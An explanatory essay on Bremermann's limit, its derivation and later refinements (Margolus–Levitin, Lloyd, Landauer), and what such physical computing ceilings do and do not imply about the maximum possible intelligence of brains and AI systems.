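# Bremermann's limit and what it implies about the maximum possible intelligence

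## What did Bremermann claim, and how did he reach the number?

Bremermann's limit is a conjectured ceiling on how fast any physical system can process information. It equals c²/h, the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.36×10^50 bits per second for every kilogram of the system's mass. The limit doesn't depend on how the system works, so it would apply to brains and to computers not yet designed. Writers on intelligence have drawn opposite lessons from it, and whether either lesson follows depends on what the number measures. Some note that brains operate far below the limit and conclude that far greater minds are possible. Others point out that even a computer running at the limit would fail at many problems if it could only try every possibility in turn.

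Hans-Joachim Bremermann (1926–1996) was a German-born mathematician. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *Hans-Joachim Bremermann*, he solved a major problem in complex analysis and then studied computation, evolution and artificial intelligence at Berkeley. He had earlier written programs for MANIAC, John von Neumann's early computer, and MacTutor's *Hans-Joachim Bremermann* records that he found this very frustrating.

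### The claim

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, Bremermann (1962) conjectured that no data processing system, "whether artificial or living", can process more than 2×10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. Most of the paper is about evolution as a method of search. He presents the limit first to show that speed alone would not make a search feasible when there are too many possibilities.

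A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Anything with n equally likely states can carry log₂ n bits, so a coin toss carries one bit and a choice among eight equally likely options carries three. Bremermann defined processing a number of bits as transmitting that many bits over one or more channels inside the system. In a digital computer, the connections between the arithmetic unit and the memory are channels, and so is the arithmetic unit itself, from its input to its output. The processing rate is the total number of bits that flow through all the channels each second. It measures traffic, so a bit that moves between memory and processor a thousand times counts a thousand times, whether or not the calculation is useful.

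The mass in the formula is the mass of a self-contained system, including its power supply. Without that condition, a tiny device could easily exceed the bound by drawing energy from outside. The bound applies to both serial machines, which do one thing at a time, and parallel ones. Some people who saw Bremermann's bound found it too imprecise and would have preferred sharper estimates for particular systems. He agreed that such estimates were desirable, but thought his own was valuable because it was universal.

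### The derivation

The argument uses two equations and one inequality from physics. The first equation, Einstein's E = mc², gives the energy equivalent of a mass m. One gram corresponds to about 9×10^20 ergs, or 25 million kilowatt-hours. Light and other waves deliver their energy in packets called quanta. The second equation, E = hν, gives the energy of a quantum of frequency ν, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6×10^-27 erg-seconds.

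The inequality is Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, which Bremermann wrote as ΔE·Δt ≥ h. He took it to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot determine an energy more precisely than h/Δt. In *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990) call this reading popular but warn that it is not a theorem.

Bremermann began from the premise that a machine can act on information only if something physical represents it. Von Neumann had called the physical quantities that represent information "markers". Examples include a hole in a punch card and the magnetization of a ferrite core, the small magnetic ring that stored a bit in computers of the time. A marker with n possible states can represent at most log₂ n bits.

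He then supposed that the markers are energy levels. If the machine has a total energy E_max for the markers and can distinguish levels only when they are at least ΔE apart, the energy divides into n = E_max/ΔE distinguishable steps. One marker that ranges over all the steps holds log₂(n + 1) bits, while two markers with half the energy each together hold 2·log₂(n/2 + 1). For n = 8, these are about 3.2 and 4.6 bits. The energy holds the most bits when it is split as finely as possible, in this case into eight markers that each have just enough energy to be on or off, which together hold eight bits. In general, the energy can represent at most E_max/ΔE bits.

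Physics bounds both parts of that fraction. The machine cannot devote more energy to its markers than its whole mass contains, so E_max is at most mc². The uncertainty relation keeps ΔE from falling below h/Δt. Dividing one by the other gives the most that the machine can read during the time Δt:

(mc²/h)·Δt bits, or mc²/h bits per second.

Real computers seldom store information in energy levels, so a limit that held only for those that did would be of little interest. Bremermann argued that receiving information through a channel requires measuring a signal that varies in time, such as a voltage or the arrival of photons, and that any such measurement "seems" to be equivalent to a measurement of energy. For frequency, the equivalence follows from E = hν. Signals that use polarization or spin have extra dimensions, which he treated as additional channels that must share the same total energy.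 The universality of the limit depends on this equivalence, which he made plausible but did not prove.

Bremermann thought the estimate was generous, since part of any computer's mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and cannot carry markers. Also, ΔE is an average deviation, so a reading at the limit of accuracy will sometimes be wrong. Digital computation tolerates very few errors, and the redundancy needed to correct them would lower the effective rate.

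### The figures in circulation

The limit appears in print with different numbers because of rounding and differences in units. In the 1962 paper's units, c² is about 9×10^20, which Bremermann rounded up to 10^21. Dividing by h (6.6×10^-27) then gives 1.5×10^47, which he rounded up again to 2×10^47. Rounding up did no harm because he wanted an upper bound. Later reference works have often copied the rounded figure, as Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Bremermann's Limit* does. Without the rounding, c²/h is 1.36×10^47 bits per second per gram, or 1.36×10^50 per kilogram.

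To illustrate the limit, Bremermann imagined a computer as massive as the Earth. He wanted a quantitative statement rather than the general argument, which others had made, that computers must have some limit because the universe contains a finite number of elementary particles. The Earth's mass is just under 6×10^27 grams, so the computer would process at most about 1.2×10^75 bits per second. A year has about π×10^7 seconds, and he put the age of the Earth at between 10^9 and 10^10 years. Over 10^10 years, the computer would process at most roughly 4×10^92 bits, which he gave as about 10^93. With the unrounded limit and today's estimate of 4.5 billion years, the total would be nearer 10^92. Because the conjecture also covers organisms, the same figure is an upper limit on the number of bits that all life on Earth can have processed since it began.

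The number later became the threshold for calling a problem transcomputational, meaning that it requires processing more than 10^93 bits. The essay *Transcomputational Problems* traces the term to Bremermann. The threshold has no deeper physical meaning, since assuming a heavier planet or a longer computing time would change it.

### Access time and heat

In November 1960, before the 1962 paper, Bremermann told W. W. Bledsoe, who led a research group in Palo Alto, about the conjecture. Bledsoe at once saw a consequence for computer memory. His one-page note, *A Basic Limitation on the Speed of Digital Computers* (1961), applies the conjecture to memory access time, the time a machine needs to measure a piece of stored information and bring it to the place of use.

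As Bremermann retells the argument, two requirements pull against each other. If b is the limit per gram and ΔT the access time, a gram of matter can hold at most b·ΔT bits that are readable within that time. A machine of volume V and density d therefore holds at most V·d·b·ΔT bits, and a short access time calls for a large machine. But signals cannot outrun light. The average path through the machine is about the cube root of V/4, and in the best design the travel time equals the measuring time, which makes V about 4(c·ΔT)³. A short access time therefore also calls for a small machine. The smallest conceivable machine holds two bits, which gives

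4·d·b·c³·ΔT⁴ ≥ 2.

If density is no more than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, ΔT cannot be shorter than about 10^-20 seconds. Osmium is slightly denser than that, but the fourth power makes the difference negligible. The bound is very loose, because the two-bit machine that would attain it is far smaller than an atom and has about the mass of an electron, and the density of ordinary matter means little at that scale. The bound limits a serial machine, such as a Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of step-by-step computation), to no more than about 10^20 steps per second. It does not limit the total rate of a large machine, which can process data in parallel.

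Heat sets a separate limit, which Bremermann recognized was far more important for the computers of his day. The physicist Léon Brillouin had shown that observing a simple vibrating system increases entropy. From this, Bremermann derived the minimum energy a machine must dissipate per bit. This minimum is kT ln 2 at low frequencies, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, and it rises to hν once hν exceeds kT. At room temperature, he placed the crossover at about 4×10^12 cycles per second. Computers then ran at between 10^6 and 10^9 cycles per second, and today's processors, at a few times 10^9, are still well below the crossover. He concluded that an energy-efficient machine should run cold and spread its work over many slow channels.

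His two results are hard to reconcile. If each bit really required kT ln 2 of energy, a kilogram of matter working at the limit at room temperature would give off about 4×10^29 watts, a thousand times the output of the Sun, and would use up its mass-energy in less than a trillionth of a second. The 1962 derivation limits how fast a machine could read its markers but doesn't address how long it could keep running.

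### Shannon's formula and the 1967 version

Bremermann gave one objection a heading of its own in the paper, "Criticism". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that a channel can carry at most

ν_max·log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second,

where ν_max is its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it transmits, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If all the energy of the machine goes into the highest possible frequency, ν_max is mc²/h, and the capacity becomes (mc²/h)·log₂(1 + S/N). This agrees with Bremermann's limit only when signal and noise are equally strong. At a ratio of 3 the capacity is twice the limit, and at a ratio of 1,023 it is ten times the limit. As Bekenstein and Schiffer note, Shannon's formula allows the capacity to grow without bound as the noise falls to zero, for instance when someone cools the channel.

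Bremermann had left thermal noise out of his derivation, so he could not rely on it to limit the ratio. Instead, he proposed interpreting N as quantum noise, the fluctuation of the measured quantity itself, which cooling cannot remove. That reconciles the two results if quantum noise is always about as strong as the signal, but he did not show that it is. He conceded that his argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem", so he called the result a conjecture.

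Bremermann (1967) returned to the subject in *Quantum noise and information*, this time considering communication. The paper lists light, quantum effects and thermodynamics as the physical barriers that confine every computer, and argues that the mass of a closed system limits its capacity to transmit data. The argument now starts from a single quantum instead of markers with finely divided energy levels. A signal of frequency ν comes in quanta of energy hν, and no quantum can have more energy than the whole system contains. The frequency therefore cannot exceed mc²/h, the same expression as before. Because a quantum has a mass equivalent, each bit per second requires a mass of at least h/c², or about 7×10^-51 kilograms.

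This approach makes Shannon's formula part of the derivation. Bekenstein and Schiffer describe how Bremermann took the highest frequency that the energy allows as the bandwidth, reasoning that a signal must contain at least one quantum, and how he equated the noise with the energy uncertainty of a signal of limited duration. They find the second step obscure. His final bound for a signal of energy E was (E/h)·log₂(1 + 4π) bits per second, about 3.8 times the figure that the 1962 reasoning gives for the same energy. For a kilogram of matter converted entirely into signal, that would be 5×10^50 bits per second. The value now called Bremermann's limit is still c²/h, from the first derivation.

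## Does the limit survive in modern physics?

Bremermann derived c²/h from an interpretation of the uncertainty relation that physicists have since rejected, but later proofs that don't rely on it give ceilings of the same form, a small factor times energy divided by Planck's constant. These ceilings limit more specific things than "processing". One applies to the bits a signal can carry, and another to how often a system can change into a distinguishable state. It is less clear that energy limits the number of steps in a computation.

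### The error about measurement

Bremermann assumed that a measurement lasting Δt cannot determine an energy more precisely than h/Δt. The better-known uncertainty relation, between position and momentum, follows from the way quantum mechanics represents both quantities as mathematical operators. Time generally has no such operator, so the same proof doesn't work for energy and time. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm gave the energy–time relation a sound meaning almost twenty years after Heisenberg proposed it, by showing that it concerns how fast a system changes (Deffner and Campbell, 2017, *Quantum speed limits*). If ΔE is the spread in a system's energy, the system needs a time of at least πħ/(2ΔE), where ħ is h/2π, to reach a state that a measurement can tell apart from the starting state with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal and call this kind of minimum time a quantum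 speed limit.

In 1961 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed that the energy-time uncertainty relation doesn't set a minimum time for measuring an energy to a given accuracy, so a short measurement can in principle be very precise. This undercuts the step in Bremermann's derivation that requires energy levels to be at least h/Δt apart. Without that step, his argument doesn't rule out a machine that divides its energy more finely and reads more bits in the same time.

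Bekenstein and Schiffer raise a related objection to the 1967 version, which treated energy uncertainty as the noise in Shannon's formula. They argue that Shannon's theory describes signals classically, as continuous functions of time, so one cannot derive a quantum result directly from it.

Even so, they judged that other arguments had vindicated Bremermann's work "to some extent". One was Bekenstein's, based on black hole physics, which suggests a limit on how much information a body of given energy and radius can hold. Because the body cannot pass a receiver faster than light, the rate at which it can deliver information is also limited, to about 57 times E/h bits per second for a body of energy E.

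A tighter argument comes from counting the possible signals. If a signal lasts a time τ and is treated as repeating, each quantum in it has an energy that is a whole multiple of h/τ. With at most three of these units of energy, there are seven possible signals: no quanta, a single quantum of one, two or three units, a one-unit quantum with a two-unit quantum, two one-unit quanta, and three one-unit quanta. Seven signals can encode slightly less than three bits. Bekenstein and Schiffer proved that n units of energy allow at most 2ⁿ signals, and so at most n bits. A signal of energy E therefore carries at most E/h bits per second. If E is mc², this is exactly Bremermann's limit.

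The proof covers a single channel. When many channels share the energy, the choice of channel can also carry information, and the bound rises with the logarithm of the number of channels, reaching about 20 times E/h for a million channels. The increase disappears if every signal has to put quanta into a fixed fraction of the channels, as Bekenstein and Schiffer think happens in the optic nerve. They left computation out of their review because they thought its relation to communication was too poorly understood.

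Later work has derived the communication bound more rigorously. In *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of quantum learning*, Acconcia and Deffner (2017) criticize the older derivation for relying on weak estimates and plausibility arguments, and recover the bound as a special case of one based on quantum speed limits. In *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production*, Deffner (2019) obtains bounds of the same type by combining a speed limit with a theorem on how much a system's entropy can change when its state changes slightly.

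### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

For computation, the sound replacement is a theorem about changes of state. Mandelstam and Tamm's result leaves a loophole, because a system can have a small average energy and an enormous energy spread, in which case their minimum time is close to zero. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed it. They proved that a system with average energy E, counted from the lowest energy it can have, needs a time

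t ≥ πħ/(2E) = h/(4E)

to reach an orthogonal state.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies E_n, and each component has a probability p_n. As time passes, the phase of each component rotates at the rate E_n/ħ. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n·exp(−iE_n·t/ħ),

and the two states are orthogonal when S is zero. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards. Setting x to E_n·t/ħ and averaging over the components gives

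Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π)·Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), which is the theorem.

A system that combines the energies 0 and 2E in equal parts reaches the limit exactly, but it only alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long sequence of mutually orthogonal states can go only half as fast, taking h/(2E) per state.

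The theorem assumes that the law governing the system doesn't change with time. Laboratory quantum computers don't meet this condition because outside equipment drives them with varying fields. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) therefore uses Mandelstam and Tamm's bound for such machines instead. Bremermann's requirement that the mass include the power supply helps here because, once the control equipment counts as part of the machine, the whole system is isolated and the theorem applies.

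*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches this limit and shows that a system cannot reach it if its state is a random mixture that includes every possibility. *Approaching the Quantum Speed Limit in Quantum Gates with Geometric Control* (2025) extends the theorem from single states to quantum gates, the elementary operations of a quantum computer. For gates too, a system reaches the limit only when it behaves essentially like one with two levels.

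### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy, 8.99×10^16 joules, goes into computing, the maximum rate is

2E/(πħ) = 4mc²/h ≈ 5.4×10^50 operations per second.

This is four times c²/h, because the theorem allows a change every h/(4E), while Bremermann's reasoning allowed one bit every h/E. For a long sequence of different states, the figure would be 2.7×10^50, or twice c²/h. Lloyd used the faster rate because he considered each logic gate separately, and a gate that only flips a bit alternates between two states. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total rate, since each gate slows down in proportion.

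Bremermann's figure and Lloyd's count different things, so the factor of four between them doesn't mean that Bremermann set his limit too low. Bremermann counted every bit that passed through a channel, even if nothing changed it on the way. Lloyd counts operations, each of which is a change to an orthogonal state and may act on several bits. Margolus and Levitin draw the same distinction between their theorem and Bremermann's bound, which they class as a limit on communication. The distinction often gets lost. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), for example, presents Bremermann's bound as a limit on bit flips. The similar size of the figures is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because any rate built only from an energy and Planck's constant must be a multiple of E/h.

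Lloyd's laptop is a thought experiment. To use all its energy, it would have to convert all its matter into radiation, and its memory would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Lloyd estimated the memory's capacity at 2.13×10^31 bits from the entropy of that radiation. Including 10,000 times as many kinds of particles would increase this figure only tenfold.

Errors would be a further problem because the laptop has to expel the bits that go wrong. Lloyd assumed that they leave as heat radiation from its surface. Even at that temperature, the surface could radiate them fast enough only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion failed. The power flowing through the machine would then be 4×10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. At that rate, energy equal to the laptop's entire mass-energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a real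 machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

His estimate for ordinary matter is much lower. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the normal electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. The total would be roughly 10^40 operations per second, more than ten orders of magnitude below the laptop's. Nobody knows how to build that machine either. Its memory would be seriously difficult to read, since even 10^23 bits would take about 10,000 years to read and rewrite one at a time at 10^12 bits per second.

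*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) explains that gates in small quantum devices reach the theorem's limit if E includes only the energy of the interactions that drive them. The rest of the energy stays in the mass of the particles and does no computing. Conventional electronics fall far short even by this measure, because each gate moves millions of electrons.

### Steps that measurement cannot tell apart

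Lloyd's figure limits computation only if every step ends in a state orthogonal to the previous one. Conventional digital computers meet this condition because a stored 0 must be reliably distinguishable from a stored 1, but Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that quantum computers don't have to.

Jordan's system runs a sequence of G gates using a built-in clock, which is a row of numbered positions with one marker that moves along it. Each move forward applies the next gate. In quantum mechanics the marker can be spread over many positions at once, like a wave. Jordan spreads it over a stretch about as long as the whole sequence, and adds idle steps before the first gate and after the last. The wave begins among the early idle steps, passes over the gates and ends among the late ones. The system goes through only about three orthogonal states in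 the process, however many gates there are. The time at which each gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates must act in order because the wave has to cross the positions in sequence. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end finds the completed computation with a probability of at least 88%.

The number of gates per second per joule grows in proportion to G, so it has no fixed maximum.

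In Jordan's basic design, the ratio of speed to energy grows only because the energy falls, and longer computations run more slowly. Raising the speed at constant energy would take ever stronger interactions between the parts, and Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this. It is also unknown whether such a low-energy computation could be protected from noise. His energy figure excludes the rest mass of the components, whose number grows with the length of the computation. The design therefore removes the general proof that no machine could get more than 5.4×10^50 operations per second from a kilogram, but it offers no way to do so.

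Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a simpler example. A machine receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. A classical machine keeps a running count, so it must fully flip at least one stored bit for each 1. Sinitsyn uses a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and rotates it by 1/n of a full flip for each 1. The qubit ends in opposite states for remainders of 0 and n, so one measurement at the end always gives a correct answer. Each rotation needs only 1/n of the energy of a full flip in the same time, or 1/n of the time at the same energy.

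The trick works because nobody needs to read the intermediate counts, and the final measurement yields only one bit. Sinitsyn admits that the problem looks artificial. Small errors in the rotations accumulate, and he estimated that trapped-ion hardware of the time could process about 10,000 characters with a 10% chance of error. He doubts that Jordan's scheme can be fairly compared with an ordinary computer, because the scheme simulates a circuit and may not allow errors to be corrected using little energy.

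*A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) helps explain why partial steps can take little energy and time. Nasr found that for small changes in the average value of a measurable quantity, the minimum product of energy and time is proportional to the square of the change, so a change one tenth as large can need as little as one hundredth of the product. He also proved that no general bound can be directly proportional to the change.

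Energy does limit how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state. Lloyd's limit therefore still applies to a machine that records each intermediate result in readable form. Jordan argues that limiting the steps of every possible computer requires further assumptions about how strongly its parts interact, how densely they can be packed and how fast signals travel. If the parts are a tenth of a nanometre apart, about the width of an atom, even a signal at the speed of light takes 3×10^-19 seconds to travel between them.

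### Gravity and time dilation

Gravity limits how closely the parts can be packed. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, points out that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A processor that does one thing at a time cannot finish an operation before light has crossed the processor, so a smaller one can be faster. But a processor that is too small for its mass collapses into a black hole. Gorelik combines these conditions with Bremermann's energy argument and finds a minimum operation time of √(Gh/c⁵), where G is the gravitational constant. This is about 10^-43 seconds for any mass, which allows about 10^43 bits per second.

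Gorelik presents this as a replacement for Bremermann's limit, but it restricts only serial processing. Lloyd's laptop works in parallel, and each of its bits changes about 10^19 times per second. That is far below Gorelik's maximum, so his limit does not reduce the machine's total processing rate.

Under relativity, a computer's clock can run faster than its user's, which gives the user more computation per second of waiting, although the computer performs no more operations per second of its own time. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer has infinite time to run while the user waits a finite time. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, find that quantum effects prevent this infinite gain. In flat space, for example, the user has to accelerate, and acceleration makes empty space appear hot.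 A user who can survive a temperature T gains at most a factor of e^(πkTτ/ħ) during a wait of τ. At room temperature the exponent is about 10^14 for each second of waiting, so the bound rules out little besides infinite gains.

### Energy present and energy dissipated

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must dissipate energy when it erases information, not in every logical operation. Lloyd explains that this is why Bremermann was wrong to conclude that a machine must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, which had seemed to make his speed limit unreachable. Von Neumann had similarly suggested that every logical operation dissipates this much. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so when a computer resets a bit, the difference between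 the old 0 and the old 1 has to go somewhere, and it becomes heat if it goes into the random motion of molecules.

The two limits therefore concern different uses of energy. Bremermann's limit and the Margolus–Levitin theorem restrict how fast a machine can compute for each joule it contains, while Landauer's principle restricts the number of erasures for each joule it gives off as heat. By the theorem, one joule supports up to 6×10^33 operations per second for as long as it stays in the machine. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) puts the minimum energy per erasure at room temperature at 3×10^-21 joules, so a joule of heat allows about 3×10^20 erasures in total. Current processors use far more energy than that minimum.

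A computer can avoid the heat loss Landauer identified by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so its output doesn't always reveal its inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original values. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps of this kind can carry out any computation. The machine can copy out its answer and then run backwards, which resets its working memory without erasing anything. In principle, the energy for each step returns to the supply. Engineers have built circuits this way that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

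Reversible computing thus removes the conflict between Bremermann's two results, because heat does not prevent an error-free reversible machine from running at the speed limit. Real machines make errors, however, and correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong. By Landauer's principle, each discarded bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat. A fast computer's error rate therefore determines how much heat it must give off.

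## Does the distance to the limit show that far greater minds are possible?

Bremermann's limit is about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, and a human brain processes a tiny fraction of that. Some writers conclude that minds far greater than ours must be possible. In *Xenology*, a study of what extraterrestrial life might be like, Freitas (1979) estimated that a 70-kilogram person processes at least 10^12 bits per second, whereas the limit for the same mass is about 10^52. He called people "woefully inefficient thinkers", since by these figures they reach one part in 10^40 of what is possible.

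The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion needs two more premises. The first is that a machine can approach the limit, or at least get usefully closer to it. Lloyd warns that nobody can guarantee this, however ingenious computer designers become. The second is that more computation makes a mind more intelligent, but Bremermann's limit applies to all information processing, whether or not it is useful.

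Intelligence may also have limits that don't come from physics. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that the physical limits on machines are probably much looser than the biological limits on brains. But he suggests that intelligence might have other limits, similar to Dunbar's number. That number, inferred from brain and group sizes in primates, limits each person to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but little reason to think that those limits are far above us. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy cites Bremermann among those who have studied the limits of hardware, but suggests that software may be the bigger obstacle. He also notes that some problems leave no room for improvement. For example, extra computation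 can't make a program play better checkers if it already plays perfectly.

### The Sentience Quotient

Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, turned the comparison into a scale. The Sentience Quotient, or SQ, is

SQ = log₁₀(I/M),

where I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Each point is a factor of ten. A human neuron has a mass of about 10^-10 kilograms and, by his estimate, processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second, which gives humans +13. He gave the Apple II home computer +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer about +9. A machine built from Josephson junctions, which are very light superconducting switches, would reach +23. The Venus flytrap gets +1 for counting two touches before it closes. The top of the scale is Bremermann's limit, at +50, and the bottom is −70, for a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the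 age of the universe to process one bit.

In the 1979 book, Freitas speculated that a new kind of awareness might emerge every ten points, from "reactivity" at 0 through consciousness at 10 to "universality" at 50. He offered no evidence for the higher levels and admitted that their number was arbitrary. He also scored humans at about 10 instead of 13, mainly because he divided by the mass of the whole body rather than just the neurons.

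We can learn little about a mind from its SQ, as a current AI chip shows. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that the best chips perform about 10^13 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per joule. A chip that draws 1,000 watts would then perform 10^16 operations per second, or about 10^17 bits per second at ten bits per operation. If its silicon weighs three grams, its SQ is about +19.5. If its share of the rack, power supply and cooling brings the mass to 20 kilograms, the SQ falls to about +15.7. Both scores are above Freitas's value for humans, and neither changes whether the chip runs a capable AI model or multiplies random numbers.

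Dividing by mass also removes size from the comparison, so a warehouse of identical chips scores the same as a single chip. Freitas noted that everything with neurons, from insects to mammals, falls within several points of the human value. A scale that puts honeybees close to people cannot measure what makes people more intelligent. He described SQ as a measure of maximum potential, and warned that a high-scoring brain that was very small or badly programmed "could still be very stupid".

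### One brain and three ceilings

How far the brain is from the limit depends on which limit one chooses. The comparison here assumes a brain that weighs 1.4 kilograms, uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 operations per second. That rate is at the low end of the range in *Natural Intelligence* (2025), which gives 10^15 to 10^18 if each firing of a neuron or synapse counts as one operation.

| Ceiling | Maximum for the same mass or power | Headroom |
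|---|---|---|
| Bremermann's limit | 1.9×10^50 bits per second from 1.4 kg | 35 orders of magnitude |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | 1.4×10^40 operations per second from 1.4 kg | 25 orders of magnitude |
| Landauer's principle at body temperature | 7×10^20 operations per second from 20 W | 6 orders of magnitude |

The last row assumes that each operation erases ten bits. Erasing one bit at 37 °C releases at least 3×10^-21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7×10^21 erasures, or 7×10^20 operations, per second. If the brain performed 10^18 operations per second, every figure in the last column would fall by three. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also finds about six orders of magnitude between the brain and Landauer's limit, but treats the comparison as qualitative because one arithmetic operation involves many bit operations.

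Nobody knows how to build the machines behind the first two rows. The last row gives the ceiling for a machine that erases information as it works and draws no more power than a brain. A reversible computer could exceed that ceiling, and so could any computer with a larger power supply. Even under that ceiling, computation could increase by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the case for headroom in computation doesn't depend on Bremermann's limit. It is harder to say what a mind could do with the extra computation.

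### Which limits do the popular arguments use?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known writer to connect physical limits with the future of intelligence, though he relies on Lloyd's work. In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), he estimated that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second, and assumed that computing capacity would grow at least a thousandfold every decade. Over 300 years, that is growth by a factor of 10^90, which he compared with Lloyd's estimate that the universe holds about 10^90 bits. He concluded that intelligence could saturate the universe in that time if there were a way around the speed of light, which he called a conjecture.

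The comparison mixes a growth factor for speed with an amount of memory, both 10^90. It also assumes three centuries of uninterrupted exponential growth, and so takes for granted that machines can approach the ceiling. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the peak of a one-kilogram "cold" computer at 10^42 calculations per second, 10^16 times his figure for all human brains. This peak is a hundred times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter and about a hundred-millionth of Bremermann's limit, which the epilogue doesn't mention.

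Kurzweil had a separate argument for why the computation would amount to intelligence. He expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain and run its methods on faster hardware. He thought the brain's complexity was manageable because the genome, which specifies its initial design, compresses to about 23 million bytes. His claim about greater minds rests on that argument, and the physical limit only bounds how much the hardware could compute.

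*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues, without citing Bremermann or Landauer, that much greater minds are possible. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times per second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times per second. Even if reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a human, completing a year of human thought in under an hour.

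The comparison uses transistors that already exist, so it doesn't depend on anyone approaching a distant limit. It does depend on engineers finding the right computations to run, as the supplement acknowledges. The thousand steps cover only the transmission of a spike. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to work out whether a neuron should fire, though according to the supplement it would be surprising if it took well over a thousand in series. The power needed also looks manageable. If one chip operation can replace one brain operation, running a brain of 10^15 operations per second 10,000 times faster would take about a megawatt, using Forethought's figure for the energy efficiency of present chips.

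The argument directly supports the possibility of a faster mind, but speed is only one way to be more intelligent. The supplement adds that machines could copy themselves, share experiences and work without sleep, and it treats better thinking as a further advantage.

*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post on how fast an AI could improve itself, describes Bremermann's limit as a limit on computation in a volume of space, although the limit applies to mass. Its author considers the need to manufacture chips and supply them with power a more realistic constraint.

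### Estimates closer to engineering

Forethought's note is about how far AI could progress if physical limits were the only constraint, and it doesn't use Bremermann's limit either. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts an improvement in software as if it were additional hardware. A program that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result therefore adds one order of magnitude.

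Forethought estimates how much more energy-efficient chips could become using Landauer's principle, which at room temperature allows 3×10^19 operations per joule if each operation erases ten bits. Present chips manage about 10^13, so there is room for an improvement of roughly six orders of magnitude. Only about two of these seem achievable with current ways of making chips, though reversible computing might add more.

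For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase energy capture by another factor of 3,000, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine more.

The software estimate, about 12 orders of magnitude, is the least physical of the three. No law of physics sets it, and it depends on how efficiently people learn and on a judgement about how much better a machine could do. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 operations, compared with 10^24 for everything a human learns in a lifetime. If the operations are equally useful, a machine that learned as efficiently as a human would need five orders of magnitude fewer. The note then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements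 on human learning, such as better data, more time spent studying and algorithms free of biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Together, the estimates imply gains of about 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips powered from Earth, and 32 with all the energy of the Sun. The last total is close to the 35 orders of magnitude between the brain and Bremermann's limit, but only by coincidence. Forethought multiplies gains in software and energy efficiency by the Sun's energy output, while the brain's distance from the limit is a difference in operating speed at a fixed mass.

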